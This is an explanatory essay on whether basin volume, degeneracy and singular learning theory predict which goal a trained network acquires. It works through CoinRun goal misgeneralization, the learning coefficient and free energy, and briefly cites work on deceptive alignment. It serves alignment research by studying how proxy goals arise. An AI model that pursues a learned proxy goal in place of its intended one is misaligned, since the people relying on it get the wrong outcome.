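# Basin volume, degeneracy and singular learning theory as predictors of which objective a network learns

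## What does it mean for a goal to be favored because it takes up more of parameter space?

Basin volume, degeneracy and singular learning theory are ideas about what a neural network learns when several answers fit its training data. They all assume that training tends to find the answers that fill more of the space of possible networks. Some writers extend this assumption to goals, and expect that if two goals fit the training data equally well, a network will acquire the one that more possible networks pursue.

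A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Parameter space has one dimension for each parameter, so every point in it is one complete network. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training data.

The loss of a network with only two weights can be pictured as a landscape. One weight sets the east-west position, the other sets the north-south position, and the loss is the height of the ground. Gradient descent starts somewhere on this landscape and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, computes each step from a random batch of the data, which makes the path noisy. The path ends in a valley, and there may be several, some with wide floors and some with narrow ones. Each valley represents a solution, a region of parameter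 space whose networks reach low loss in the same way. A solution's basin volume is the amount of parameter space around it in which the loss, or the behavior, stays within a stated tolerance. In the landscape, this is roughly the area of the valley floor.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over parameter space before any data arrive. The random distribution from which training takes its starting weights can serve as one. The posterior is the prior updated on the data. If a million pins are scattered over the map according to the prior, the update removes most of the pins on high ground and few of those on low ground, and the remaining pins follow the posterior. If two valley floors are at the same height, more pins remain on the wider one.

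The height of the ground depends only on the training data. Inputs from the same source as that data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Two networks at equal height can behave very differently on OOD inputs.

### CoinRun

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its weights so that its actions earn more reward. High reward here corresponds roughly to low loss. The agent in the paper played CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. It started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and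 the episode ended when the agent reached the coin. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earned the same reward during training.

The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition requires that reward in the new environment is low, and that the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of policies (rules that map what an agent observes to what it does) without goals. An agent that merely got stuck would fail the second condition.

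The agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward itself was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) stresses this point in its account of the case.

"Go to the end" only approximately describes what the agent learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it. "Move right" fits that behavior better than "move to the wall". The coin also had some effect, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

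In CoinRun, the true goal ("reach the coin") and the proxy goal ("go to the end") lead to different behavior only when the coin is moved away from the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more reliably. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later described the underlying problem in general terms in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. Suppose that such levels make up a share α of training, that the reward obtainable in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and that training stops within ε of the best achievable average reward. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this training standard but still pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment.

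Their theorem establishes that such a policy exists but doesn't give the probability that training will find it. They state that they are not modeling inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to yield some solutions over others that fit equally well. The volume argument is an attempt to account for that bias.

### The argument in five steps

StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) made the argument for reinforcement-learning goals in a short LessWrong post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*. Using CoinRun as an example, they compared "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" with "go to the end of the level". The second goal seemed simpler to them, and they expected a network to need fewer neurons to encode it. That would leave more of the weights free to vary, so the region of parameter space that encodes the goal would have more dimensions, and a method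 such as SGD would be more likely to reach it. They offered this argument as a guess.

1. Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well.
2. These settings fall into distinct solutions, and the solutions differ in size.
3. Training is more likely to land in a larger solution than in a smaller one.
4. A simpler goal constrains fewer parameters, so the solution that pursues it fills more of parameter space.
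5. Training therefore favors simpler goals.

Steps 1 and 2 are mathematical, step 3 is a claim about training, step 4 connects a claim about goals to geometry, and step 5 is the conclusion. Someone can accept the mathematics and reject the rest, or accept that training favors solutions that take up more of parameter space but doubt that simple goals correspond to such solutions.

### What each step needs

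The abundance of good settings in step 1 follows from counting constraints, as Vivek Hebbar did in a 2022 post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. If a network outputs a single number, each training example fixes that number for one input, and so removes at most one dimension from the set of networks that fit. A network with 1,000 weights that can fit 100 examples exactly will usually have a set of solutions with at least 900 dimensions. If some examples impose overlapping constraints, more directions stay free. Constraints can overlap at one solution and not at another, which is one source of the differences in size in step 2.

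Comparing the volumes of different goals requires sorting these settings by goal as well as counting them. Hebbar grouped networks by identical behavior on the training set, explicitly not on all possible inputs. In CoinRun, a coin-seeking network and an end-seeking network can behave identically on every training level, so this grouping may put them together. Separating them requires testing on levels where the coin has moved.

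StefanHex and Julian_R used a space with three parameters for the geometry in step 4. Fixing one parameter leaves a surface, and fixing two leaves a line. Both gain volume if the fixed parameters can vary slightly. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and a fixed parameter can vary by 0.01 either way, the surface becomes a slab that fills 0.02 of the cube, and the line becomes a rod that fills 0.0004 of it, fifty times less. Each further constraint divides the volume by fifty again, so a goal that needs twenty more constraints than another has a solution about 10³⁴ times smaller. Real solutions are curved and irregular, so the local learning coefficient, the rate at which volume shrinks with the tolerance, replaces this count of constraints.

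Whether training respects such ratios is the business of step 3. For the Bayesian posterior it does hold, almost by definition. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write the unnormalized posterior weight of a region U, after n training examples, as

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n · ℓ(w)) · φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U,

where w is a parameter setting, ℓ(w) its average loss on the examples and φ(w) its prior density. If the loss has the same value everywhere in two regions, the exponential is the same constant for both and cancels from their ratio. What remains is the ratio of their prior probabilities. A region with 3% of the prior ends up three times as probable as a region with 1%, however many examples there are.

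SGD differs from a Bayesian update, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that the parameters it finds need not be the ones the posterior makes most probable. The volume hypothesis is that SGD nevertheless approximates a Bayesian update. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions. In the strong version, training simply samples from the posterior, which they think is likely false for real networks. In the weaker version, which they find more realistic, training may depart from the posterior within a basin (all the parameters from which training leads to the same low-loss region), but it ends up in each basin with probability proportional to that basin's share of the prior. In both versions, the learned function depends mostly on the architecture, which makes some functions take up more of parameter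 space than others, provided the optimizer doesn't strongly favor some low-loss parameters over others.

This kind of fairness requires that the route through parameter space matter little. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger called this low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which intermediate steps improved performance first, and the size of the final region might not matter. He considered both plausible and leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

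The evidence on gradient descent is mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe earlier experiments as seemingly contradictory. In Hebbar's early runs, on networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, the dimension of a solution did not seem very predictive of whether training found it, contrary to what his geometric argument suggested. Networks that small may behave differently from large ones, so the result is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

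The formula above assumes a given set of examples, which makes it harder to apply to reinforcement learning. A game-playing agent helps to produce its own data, because its actions determine which situations it meets. For example, an agent that starts running right early in training will mostly see the consequences of running right.

The claim about goals in step 4 is the least secure part of the argument. Weights encode a policy, and none of them has to correspond to a goal. StefanHex and Julian_R noticed this and assumed that simple goals generally allow simple policies, while complex goals require complex ones. This assumption is plausible for CoinRun, because a policy that steers to the coin has to pick it out of the pixels wherever it lies, while a policy that runs right does not.

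The word "simpler" also needs a definition other than "more probable under the prior", because otherwise step 4 would be true by definition and would predict nothing. Joe Carlsmith warns against that usage in his report *Scheming AIs*. He works mostly with what he calls parameter simplicity, roughly the number of parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm, and he doubts that goals differ much in it once a network has a rich model of the world. Such a network already uses parameters to represent both simple and complicated concepts, and turning either kind into a goal may require little more than a pointer to it. In a toy calculation with 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a network that may have a trillion.

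The saving is a tiny share of the network's capacity, but it could still correspond to a large ratio of volumes because the effects of constraints multiply. If each bit halves the available space, 50 bits change the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a better objection to the idea that training favors simple goals because they free up capacity than to the volume argument. However, nobody has shown that each bit of the pointer halves the parameter space in a trained network.

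We can't conclude from CoinRun that a goal was favored because of its volume, since the result has another possible explanation. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn, and they gave two reasons why a proxy might be easier. It may rely on simpler features, which is close to the volume argument, or it may be rewarded more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained the agent where chests outnumbered keys two to one and tested it where keys outnumbered chests two to one. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. They attributed this partly to keys giving more frequent feedback than chests. That difference in feedback affects how learning proceeds, and it would exist even if the two goals filled equal volumes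 of parameter space.

If training is more likely to reach goals that take up more volume, and simple goals take up more, then the conclusion in step 5 follows, but only as a claim about probability. Any single agent is one sample. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a bias toward color over shape. A follow-up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agents detected the goal object through one particular color channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The same training procedure with a different random seed could produce a different preference. If volume determines the outcome, a goal with an overwhelming share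 of the space should appear under nearly every seed, and a preference that changes between seeds suggests solutions of more similar volume. StefanHex and Julian_R had suggested a similar test, training a few hundred copies of a network and studying where they end up, but neither had time to run it.

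## How does degeneracy make one solution larger than another?

The slab and rod calculation in the previous section assumed that every constrained parameter could vary by 0.01. In a trained network, how far a weight can vary depends on how fast the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value, and that rate differs between weights and between solutions. A solution is degenerate if its weights can move in many directions with little or no increase in loss. Curvature, the obvious measure of this freedom, is misleading for neural networks. Singular learning theory instead uses the rate at which the low-loss region shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases.

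### Flat minima and curvature

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces interest in flatness to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1997 described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with roughly constant error. Later researchers often measured flatness through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one direction. Along a direction with curvature h, moving a distance t from the minimum raises the loss by about ½ht², so the increase stays below a tolerance ε up to a distance of √(2ε/h). At a tolerance of 0.01, that distance is 0.1 for a curvature of 2 and 0.01 for a curvature of 200. Multiplying these distances over all directions gives the volume of this low-loss region, up to a constant factor.

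This works for a simple bowl but fails for networks because they have symmetries. Many networks use rectified units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If a network has one such unit, with a positive incoming weight b and a positive outgoing weight a, its output for a positive input x is abx, so only the product of the weights matters. If the network should return 1 for the input 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both fit perfectly and give the same output on every input, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second.

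Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens generally. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian isn't zero to begin with. In deeper networks, it can raise many eigenvalues at once.

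The other eigenvalue in the example is zero, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss. The formula √(2ε/h) then gives an infinite distance, and the low-loss region does have infinite area. Between a = 1 and a = A, its area is about 2√ε · ln A, which grows without limit as A does. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume at every tolerance, as long as neither layer is entirely zero. If the two layers have equally many weights, rescaling a small box of low-loss settings produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make the volume of a single box grow without limit.

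Restricting the count to a bounded region, or weighting it by the distribution of starting weights, makes the volumes finite again. Flatness may also still be useful in practice despite the rescaling result. Training usually starts from weights of moderate size and may never come near the extreme settings in the proofs, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima that generalize well in experiments tend to be flatter. They object to curvature as a definition because it can assign very different sizes to the same function.

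### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory applies to models whose Hessian may have zero eigenvalues. A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters affects the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition, as neural networks do, is singular.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's measure to a single minimum. They drew a ball around the minimum and defined V(ε) as the volume of the settings inside it whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows

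V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the positive whole number m is the multiplicity.

When m is 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). A region with λ = 3 shrinks to an eighth of its volume, so specifying parameters within the smaller region takes three more bits of information. λ is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small excess loss. A more degenerate solution has a lower λ because its weights need less precision.

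In a regular model with d parameters, the distance the parameters can move in each direction before the loss rises by ε is proportional to √ε. Multiplying these d distances gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 at every minimum, and curvature affects only the constant c. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2 and can differ between minima.

Four small examples show how much this matters at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The last column gives the region's share of the interval from −1 to 1, or of the square where both coordinates range from −1 to 1.

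| Excess loss | λ | m | Size at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | width 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | width 2 × 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | area 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | area 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The loss w² stays below 10⁻⁸ as long as w is within 10⁻⁴ of zero. For w⁴ the limit is 10⁻², so the interval is a hundred times wider. The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, so a measure based on curvature would wrongly treat w as completely free.

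With two weights, w₁² + w₂² is an ordinary bowl. Its low-loss region is a disc with a radius of 10⁻⁴ and an area of π × 10⁻⁸. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross along the two axes. The excess stays below ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε. If |w₁| is below √ε, any w₂ in the square will do, and otherwise |w₂| has to stay below √ε/|w₁|. Adding up these strips gives an area of

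4√ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε)),

which is 4 × 10⁻⁴ × 10.2, or about 4.1 × 10⁻³. This is some 130,000 times the area of the disc, though both losses have two weights. The logarithm is what the multiplicity of 2 accounts for. If the loss were w₁² alone, with w₂ completely free, λ would also be 1/2, but the area would be only 4 × 10⁻⁴.

For any product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, each weight with exponent 2k contributes the number 1/(2k). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is how many weights share it. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and m is 1. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into products. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that such a change exists near each minimum of any analytic loss, meaning one that locally equals its own power series. If the change multiplies area by a factor u^h, the contribution of u becomes (h + 1)/(2k). For the bowl, setting w₁ = u and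 w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies area by u. Then h = 1 and k = 1, so λ = 1, which matches the result from the disc.

Rescaling leaves λ unchanged. As Lau and colleagues show, a smooth and invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The change can therefore alter c but not λ or m. In the single-unit network, λ is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the objection to curvature doesn't apply to λ. The objection still applies to the volume at any particular tolerance, because that volume depends on the coordinates.

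The exponent λ describes how volume scales in the limit of small tolerance, so at a given tolerance ε the constant factor can outweigh it. The loss 10⁻⁶w² has a λ of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for w⁴, but at ε = 10⁻⁸ its interval is 0.2 wide, ten times as wide as that of w⁴. The interval for w⁴ is wider only when ε is below 10⁻¹². A lower λ therefore guarantees more volume only once the tolerance is small enough, and how small depends on the solutions.

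In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, whose two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c. The exponent is 1/4 for tolerances well above c⁴, where the w⁴ term dominates, and 1/2 for tolerances well below it. They regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the local volume itself. They measure the change in a network's outputs by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, rather than by the loss.

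### Where the freedom comes from in a network

A single hidden unit shows how much freedom a solution can gain by leaving part of the network unused. Suppose the unit has no rectifier, 100 independent inputs of equal variance, one incoming weight for each input, and one outgoing weight a. Its effect on the output depends on the product of a and each incoming weight.

If a solution needs the unit to do something specific, all 100 products have to take particular values. That leaves one free direction among the 101 weights, and λ is 50. If a solution doesn't need the unit, the products only have to be zero, which setting a to zero achieves for any incoming weights. The excess loss is then a² times the sum of the squared incoming weights, and λ is 1/2. Each halving of the tolerance therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^50 if the unit is needed, but only by √2 if it isn't. The volume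 argument for goals depends on this mechanism and on the assumption that a simpler goal takes fewer units.

Some degeneracy is common to all solutions. In a ReLU network, a unit's incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number without changing the network's output. In a transformer, each attention head has a value matrix and an output matrix, and only their product affects the result. Bushnaq and colleagues count d² free directions per head from this source, where d is the width of the head, so a head of width 64 has 4,096. Free directions that two solutions share largely cancel from the ratio of their volumes, so only degeneracy that one solution has and the other lacks can favor it.

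Bushnaq and colleagues identify several sources of this additional freedom. One is linear dependence between the activations (the outputs of the units) in a layer. The simplest case is a dead unit, which outputs zero on every training example, so its outgoing weights don't affect the loss. Another is a pair of duplicate units, because outgoing weight can move from one to the other without changing the loss. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has units. If the next layer has 100 units and the loss is otherwise quadratic, one dead unit lowers λ by 50.

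Degeneracy also arises when later layers don't use a feature. If the output doesn't respond to some combination of a layer's units, the weights that feed into that combination are free to first order, though higher-order terms in the loss can still restrict them. In the cross-shaped example, w₂ is free only while w₁ stays at zero, because moving both away from zero raises the loss.

Units can also be synchronized, meaning they switch on and off for the same training examples. A rectifier acts as an on-off switch, so synchronized units can exchange parts of their incoming weights if the outgoing weights change to compensate. Each pair usually adds two free directions. A layer whose units all switch together is the most degenerate by this count, and it does only what a single matrix multiplication could do.

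These sources can overlap, so adding up their free directions may count some twice. For example, an unused unit has the usual rescaling symmetry, but the freedom of its incoming weights already includes that symmetry. Exact dependence is also rare in practice. Nearly dependent activations leave weights nearly free, which is one reason Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to count at a finite tolerance. They use twice the coefficient as an effective number of parameters. This number equals the rank of the Hessian when some weights are completely free and the rest each add a quadratic term to the loss, but the two can differ in other cases, such as w⁴ and w₁²w₂².

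The freedom also applies only to data where the dependence holds. If a direction in a layer never varies during training, the weights that multiply it can take any value without affecting the training loss, but they may affect the output on an out-of-distribution input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes these weights toward zero and so limits their influence on new inputs.

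### Hebbar's argument from lost information

Vivek Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains overlapping constraints in terms of how a network processes its training inputs. For each training example, the behavioral gradient lists how strongly the network's output on that example responds to each weight. Moving the weights at right angles to this gradient leaves that output unchanged to first order. If the network has N weights and the gradients of all the examples span r dimensions, the set of solutions has at most N − r dimensions. For squared error at a perfect fit, r is also the rank of the Hessian.

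In his account, gradients usually become dependent because the network discards information that distinguishes some inputs from others. Suppose 11 training inputs produce identical activations at some layer, and only 8 weights come before that layer. Later layers treat all 11 inputs identically, so the inputs' gradients are the same for every later weight and can differ only for the 8 earlier ones. The 11 gradients therefore span at most 9 dimensions. At least two of the constraints are redundant, and each redundant constraint adds a free dimension. Rectifiers strengthen the effect because a unit that is switched off also sets the gradients of the weights feeding into it to zero.

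A weight can have zero gradient without being free. If a network's output is w² and the target is zero, the output's gradient at w = 0 is zero, so the bound allows one free dimension. But the loss is w⁴, so w = 0 is the only solution. Its λ is 1/4, between the 0 of a free weight and the 1/2 of an ordinary constraint, so counting free dimensions misses part of the degeneracy.

A commenter on the post warned that "information loss" must mean more than dependent gradients, or the explanation would be circular. Identical activations meet this requirement because one can check for them without computing gradients. It is less clear whether they predict the outcome of training. Early results on very small networks were disappointing, and Hebbar reported in an update that networks with more surplus parameters were less likely to end up at solutions with a rank-deficient Hessian. He guessed that less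 flat regions had become more available. If so, the size of one region isn't enough to compare two kinds of solution, because one kind may occupy many more regions than the other.

### The padding argument

The same idea applies to computer programs, without any geometry. Suppose every program is N bits long and a computation needs only k of those bits, including any that mark the end of the program. The machine ignores the other N − k bits, so they can take any values, and at least 2^(N−k) programs implement the computation. Among 100-bit programs, a computation that needs 20 bits has about 2⁸⁰ implementations, while one that needs 30 bits has about 2⁷⁰, roughly a thousand times fewer.

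A k-bit computation leaves the remaining bits of a program unused, so a program drawn uniformly at random performs it with a probability of about 2^(−k). *From SLT to AIT* points out that a uniform prior over programs therefore gives exponentially more probability to shorter ones, without any explicit preference for simplicity. The unused bits correspond to the free weights of a network. The post defines the description length of a network's function in the same way, as the logarithm of the ratio of the total prior volume to the volume of weights that match the function within ε.

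Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned volume into an actual code. Their code describes a model first and then the data with the help of that model, and gives shorter descriptions to models that fill more of parameter space. For n data points, they let the tolerance shrink in proportion to 1/n, because so few points can't justify greater precision. If the network can represent the true distribution, the code exceeds the ideal length by

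λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded. The same λ log n appears in the free energy, with which singular learning theory compares whole regions. Curvature enters only through the bounded term, so degeneracy decides the length once there is enough data.

The padding argument doesn't prove that simple functions fill more of a network's parameter space. Lau and colleagues gave a counterexample with one parameter, w, between 0 and 1. The model's output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. λ is 1/16 for the complicated function and 1/2 for the simple one. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ the complicated function fills about 32% of the interval and the simple one about 0.001%.

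Lau and colleagues consider this example contrived. They suggest that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a dial between two finished functions. If that's right, networks might be biased toward short descriptions, as random programs are, and a simpler goal could fill more of parameter space for the same reason that a shorter program has more implementations. But this bias must depend on the architecture. *From SLT to AIT* counts any family of functions with adjustable parameters as a network, including polynomials, and its author doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. Architectures that can simulate a general computer with limited time and memory are more promising. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can do this, but the author tried to prove the correspondence with programs for them and found it harder than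 expected.

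## How does singular learning theory weigh loss against complexity?

Singular learning theory ranks regions of parameter space by free energy, which is minus the logarithm of a region's unnormalized posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. After n training examples, a region's free energy is approximately n times the average loss of its best network on those examples, plus λ log n, where λ is the region's learning coefficient. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple solution (one with low λ) can have the lowest free energy on a small dataset, while a more accurate but more complex solution has the lowest on a large one.

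### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of a small region U around a solution w* is, as before, the integral of exp(−nL_n(w)) times the prior density, where L_n(w) is the average loss. This amounts to a Bayesian update if the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which is the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, state Watanabe's formula for the free energy as

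F_n(U) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

with natural logarithms throughout.

The first term comes from writing the loss as its value at w* plus an excess. The value at w* is constant over the region, so the factor exp(−nL_n(w*)) comes out of the integral. Its negative logarithm is nL_n(w*), the total loss of the best network on all n examples.

The rest of the integral contains exp(−n × excess), which is close to 1 where the excess is far below 1/n and close to 0 where it is far above. Up to a constant factor, the integral therefore measures the volume of the settings whose excess is below 1/n. At ε = 1/n, the volume law from the previous section, c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1), gives c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c. The λ log n term is the information needed to specify the weights as precisely as n examples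 require, and the (m − 1) log log n term slightly reduces the total for solutions with a multiplicity above 1.

The O_p(1) term includes everything that stays within fixed limits, with high probability, as n grows, such as the constant c, the prior density near the solution and the effects of chance. λ describes the average excess loss over the whole data source, and the excess loss on n particular examples differs from that average by chance. Watanabe proves that these differences add only an O_p(1) term, assuming a condition called relatively finite variance. Under this condition, the difference in loss between a network and the best one varies less across examples as its average shrinks.

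We can check the formula on two losses from the previous section, w² and w⁴. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1 and a million examples, the integral is about 0.00089 for w² and 0.029 for w⁴, so the second is about 32 times as large. The λ values are 1/2 and 1/4, so the λ term alone predicts a ratio of n^(1/4), which is also about 32.

### When one solution fits better

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 50 higher. B gains 0.01n from its better fit, and A gains 50 log n from its lower complexity. Both gains are in nats, and each nat multiplies the posterior odds by e, about 2.7.

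| Examples n | B's gain from loss | A's gain from λ | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | A by 361 nats |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | A by 41 nats |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | almost even |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | B by 50 nats |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | B by 424 nats |

The simpler solution is favored until n reaches the critical sample size, about 54,500. If the loss gap were 0.005, the critical sample size would be about 117,000.

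The posterior switches abruptly from A to B near the critical dataset size. Each further example there moves the log odds toward B by about 0.009 nats, so the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B within about 1,000 examples, less than 2% of the dataset. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a regular model has no such jumps. Its posterior settles into a normal distribution around a single best parameter.

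As the number of examples grows, the posterior can move through more than two solutions, each with a lower loss and higher complexity than the last. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, described a loss with ten weights. Near the best solution, the loss above its minimum is a sum of ten squares, so λ is 5. Two less accurate solutions involve only nine and eight squares, with λ values of 4.5 and 4. If the nine-square solution has a loss 0.001 above the best and the eight-square solution 0.011 above it, the posterior moves from eight squares to nine at about 280 examples and from nine to ten at about 4,170.

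The n in the formula counts training examples, not training steps. If a network makes ten passes over 50,000 images, n is 50,000 throughout, so there is one posterior for the whole run. Murfet told Filan that one might expect similar jumps as SGD processes more examples, but that the theory doesn't justify this inference. It is still a hypothesis that SGD follows the posterior at all.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the number of steps a network takes to move between two solutions depends exponentially on the difference in their free energies. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them first memorized the training examples and later generalized. The free-energy difference explained little of the variation in how long this took. In a second experiment,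 with 60 networks, even the direction of the trend depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Free energy may still indicate which solution has higher posterior probability, but these results give little reason to use it to predict how long a transition takes.

### When both solutions fit equally well

If the losses are equal, the first term cancels and the log odds in favor of the simpler solution are Δλ log n, where Δλ is the difference between the two learning coefficients. For Δλ = 5 and a million examples, this is 5 × 13.8, or 69 nats, which is odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. Each doubling of the dataset multiplies these odds by 2⁵, or 32, so there is no critical sample size in this case.

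The earlier regions with 3% and 1% of the prior kept the same ratio as examples were added only because the loss was constant throughout both. The loss rises around most solutions, so more data rules out more of the neighborhood. This happens more slowly around a solution with a lower λ.

Watanabe calls this preference internal model selection. A statistician choosing between a straight line and a cubic curve can use the Bayesian information criterion, which scores each one by its total loss plus (d/2) log n, where d is its number of parameters, and pick the lower score. The free energy formula has the same form, with λ in place of d/2, but it compares regions of a single network's parameter space instead of separate models. A solution's λ depends on the training distribution, so changing that distribution can change λ.

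In a comment on Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Murfet argues that the outcome at large n depends on how many bits it takes to come closer to a solution, which λ measures. The overall volume of a region, he says, affects only the constant term. He was replying to Skalse, who had said something close to "the bigger basin wins" while warning that this was very loose. The distinction matters for the volume argument about goals because a goal whose solution fills a large part of parameter space has an advantage that stays the same as data accumulate, while a goal with a lower λ has an advantage that grows.

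### Expected test error

The formula also lets us estimate the expected test error of Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by posterior probability. The loss on the next example equals the increase in the free energy of the whole parameter space from adding that example to the dataset. On average, the nL term adds the loss of the best network, and the λ term adds λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. Expected test error therefore exceeds the best network's loss by about λ/n. If λ is 50, the excess is 0.005 nats per example after 10,000 examples and 0.0005 after 100,000.

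This derivation assumes that the next example comes from the same distribution as the first n, so the result applies only to test data from the training distribution. In CoinRun, for example, λ/n wouldn't predict what an agent does once the coin has moved.

Ordinary test error also differs from Bayesian error because it measures one trained network rather than an average over the posterior. A closer equivalent is the Gibbs generalization error, the expected error of a single network drawn at random from the posterior. Murfet notes that it depends on the singular fluctuation as well as on λ. Applying this to a network trained by SGD requires a further assumption about where SGD ends up.

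### The assumptions behind the formula

The standard theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Real datasets violate this assumption when they contain near-copies or many passages from the same document. For instance, 6,000 distinct examples repeated ten times make a dataset of 60,000, which exceeds the critical size of 54,500 in the example above but provides only enough evidence for the simpler solution. Training a game-playing agent also violates the assumption, because the data change with the agent's policy. Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reward, assuming that episodes are independent even if they come from different policies. In practice, each new policy depends on earlier episodes, so this assumption is also an idealization.

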